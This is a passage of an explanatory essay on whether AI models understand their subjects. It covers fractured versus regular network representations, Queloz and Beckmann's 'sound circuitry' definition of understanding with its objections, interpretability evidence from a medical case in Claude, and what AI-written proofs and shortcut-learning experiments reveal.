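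| Taxi network trained on shortest routes | A poor street map | It lacks most of what it needs |
| Syllogisms | A circuit for logical form | Circuits for content outweigh it |
| Rhyme scheme | Nobody has looked | Unknown |

In most of these cases, it seems misleading to say without qualification that the system understands its subject. The syllogism circuit may be sound, but people use the whole model, which rejects valid arguments. It would be equally misleading to say that the model has no grasp of logical form, because that would suggest it has to learn logic from scratch.

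### Two networks that draw the same butterfly

Kumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that fracture is a deeper problem than occasional failures, and that a network can have it even when its output is almost perfect. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example, which involves small networks that take the position of a point in a picture and return its colour. One comes from Picbreeder, a website where users repeatedly chose the pictures they liked and a program altered the networks behind them to produce new pictures. Users arrived at a butterfly this way, and the researchers then trained another network in the ordinary way to copy the picture.

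The two butterflies look nearly identical. In the Picbreeder network, pictures of how strongly each unit responds at each point are simple and mostly symmetrical, like the butterfly. In the trained copy, they are irregular and don't follow the butterfly's shape. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representations "fractured" because it represents related things separately, and "entangled" because it mixes unrelated things together.

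If understanding depends only on output, the two networks understand the butterfly equally well. Davies's test for tacit knowledge could distinguish them. If one mechanism in the Picbreeder network shapes both wings, a change to it should alter both. In a fractured network, each wing could have its own causes, so a change might alter only one.

Kumar and colleagues blame fractured representations on ordinary training, in which small corrections to the weights gradually reduce the error. But the addition network learned this way too, and it computes all its answers with a few regular waves. So ordinary training doesn't always lead to fractured representations, though it may do so more often when a task has no such neat solution.

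Sheppard and colleagues tried to encourage regular representations directly. They trained an extra network, which they call a unified factored organiser, to compress the main network's internal activity. The main network had to do its task while keeping its activity easy to compress. When it learned to draw the butterfly, its internal pictures became visibly more regular.

On division modulo 97, a transformer with weight decay and the fastest version of the organiser typically generalised in about a twelfth as many steps as one with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the organiser could cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 100. These figures count only the main network's training steps, not the work of training the organiser.

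The result supports the idea that compressible representations help a network find a general rule. It doesn't show that a network without an organiser understands division any less once it has learned to divide. The ordinary transformer also reached nearly perfect accuracy, and its internal activity had become highly regular by then. We don't yet know whether the method would make a language model's abilities less uneven.

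### Testing the sound-circuitry definition

Queloz and Beckmann propose a definition that would settle such cases by looking inside the system. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from sound circuitry that is

- present in the model,
- active in that case,
- applied correctly to it, and
- in control of the output.

Circuitry is sound for a task to the extent that its internal states match the relevant parts of the subject and the relations between them, and this match is not accidental. The circuitry must also use the match in a way that would reliably produce correct answers if it controlled the network's output. Several mechanisms can be sound together even if none is sound alone.

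They also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth increases with the accuracy and generality of the circuitry, and hold increases with how reliably that circuitry controls the model's behavior. The taxi network trained on random walks has considerable depth, but its hold is weaker on difficult routes. Its map is an example of state-of-the-world understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's three-tier scheme.

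The definition of sound circuitry looks circular, since circuitry counts as sound partly because it would give correct answers. If that were the only requirement, explaining a correct answer by sound circuitry would be like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep.

In the taxi case, requiring a match with the subject keeps the definition from merely renaming success, because researchers could compare the network's internal map with the streets of Manhattan separately from checking its routes. The network trained on shortest routes did badly on that comparison even though it nearly always found the shortest route.

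They could also check separately whether the network applied its map correctly, by comparing the strongest internal position with the taxi's true one. No such check exists for the bad rhyme, so saying that GPT-4o has sound circuitry but failed to apply it only redescribes the mistake. Queloz and Beckmann accept that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the circuitry was missing, inactive, misapplied or outweighed.

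The definition is also circular about trust. Queloz and Beckmann introduce sound circuitry as whatever justifies trusting a model, but they want the concept of understanding to help people decide when to trust one. The definition doesn't help a doctor with a puzzling patient until someone has found the model's circuitry and checked it against the disease.

The pocket calculator is also a problem for the definition. Its logic gates match the structure of addition by design and control every answer, so if the definition applied to calculators, a calculator would understand addition, with complete hold and modest depth. Queloz and Beckmann could accept this, since they offer their definition only for AI models and mainly as a guide to trust, and people can trust a calculator. But the definition would then no longer capture what most people think a calculator lacks.

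### Applying it to the largest models

Researchers can apply parts of the definition to language models in daily use. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure. Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. The researchers found that the woman's symptoms had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that these had activated features for other symptoms of the condition. When they suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude's main suggestion changed to asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a bile duct problem.

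This is good evidence that Claude connected the symptoms through the disease in that case. We can infer little from it about other diseases, because the connections are specific to this one. Showing that Claude understands medicine would require similar evidence across a huge range of cases.

Showing that a model does *not* understand something is even harder. According to Queloz and Beckmann, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes twenty searches of the small language model GPT-2 for a circuit that could do a given task alone. The searches found several circuits with little overlap. So if researchers find a known circuit inactive, another may be doing the same task. To rule out sound circuitry, they would need something close to a complete account of the model.

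Such an account isn't in sight for the largest models. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team is moving away from trying to explain networks completely, because this has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text have worked better, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

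Queloz and Beckmann reply that many claims about understanding don't need a complete account. Researchers can study a particular type of task, test a model on new cases, or change irrelevant details and check whether its answers stay the same. These are sensible tests, but the behavioural ones bring back some of the uncertainty that the definition was supposed to remove. For now, the definition can support narrow claims about large models much better than broad ones.

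It is also unclear where the system ends. A model that must answer at once can do less than one that can write out intermediate steps. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment on a reasoning model, which is trained to work through problems in writing, and the base model it was made from. The base model already had internal patterns for moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. When researchers added a simple program that chose which move to activate next, the base model closed most of the gap in problems solved, although the program contributed no knowledge of the subject. If understanding requires control of the output, the base model and the program together may understand something that the base model alone does not.

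### What success at hard problems shows

Current systems perform far better than most of the models in these experiments. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. In his post *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the most important result in the field so far that year.

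These proofs are strong evidence that such systems do more than retrieve stored answers. Nobody could have put a proof of this theorem into a table like the one in Block's machine, because no proof was known. A system that produces such a proof must be able to combine ideas in new ways over many steps.

They are weaker evidence about how it does so. Both proofs have versions that a computer program can check line by line. With such a checker, a system can make many attempts and keep only those that pass, so even an unreliable process can produce a correct proof. The indifferentists have a good case here, because mathematicians can rely on a checked proof without deciding whether its author understood it.

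In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it was often inconsistent about what could come next. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old, and their mistakes are poor evidence that systems able to prove new theorems can't reason abstractly.

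The older experiments are still evidence that one ability doesn't guarantee another. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones reliably, but largely by relying on the names of actors who tended to appear in one kind of review or the other. When researchers swapped the names, its classification often changed. A proof checker would reject a proof of a hard theorem that depended on this kind of shortcut, but a medical diagnosis could depend on one, and the doctor has no program that checks it line by line.
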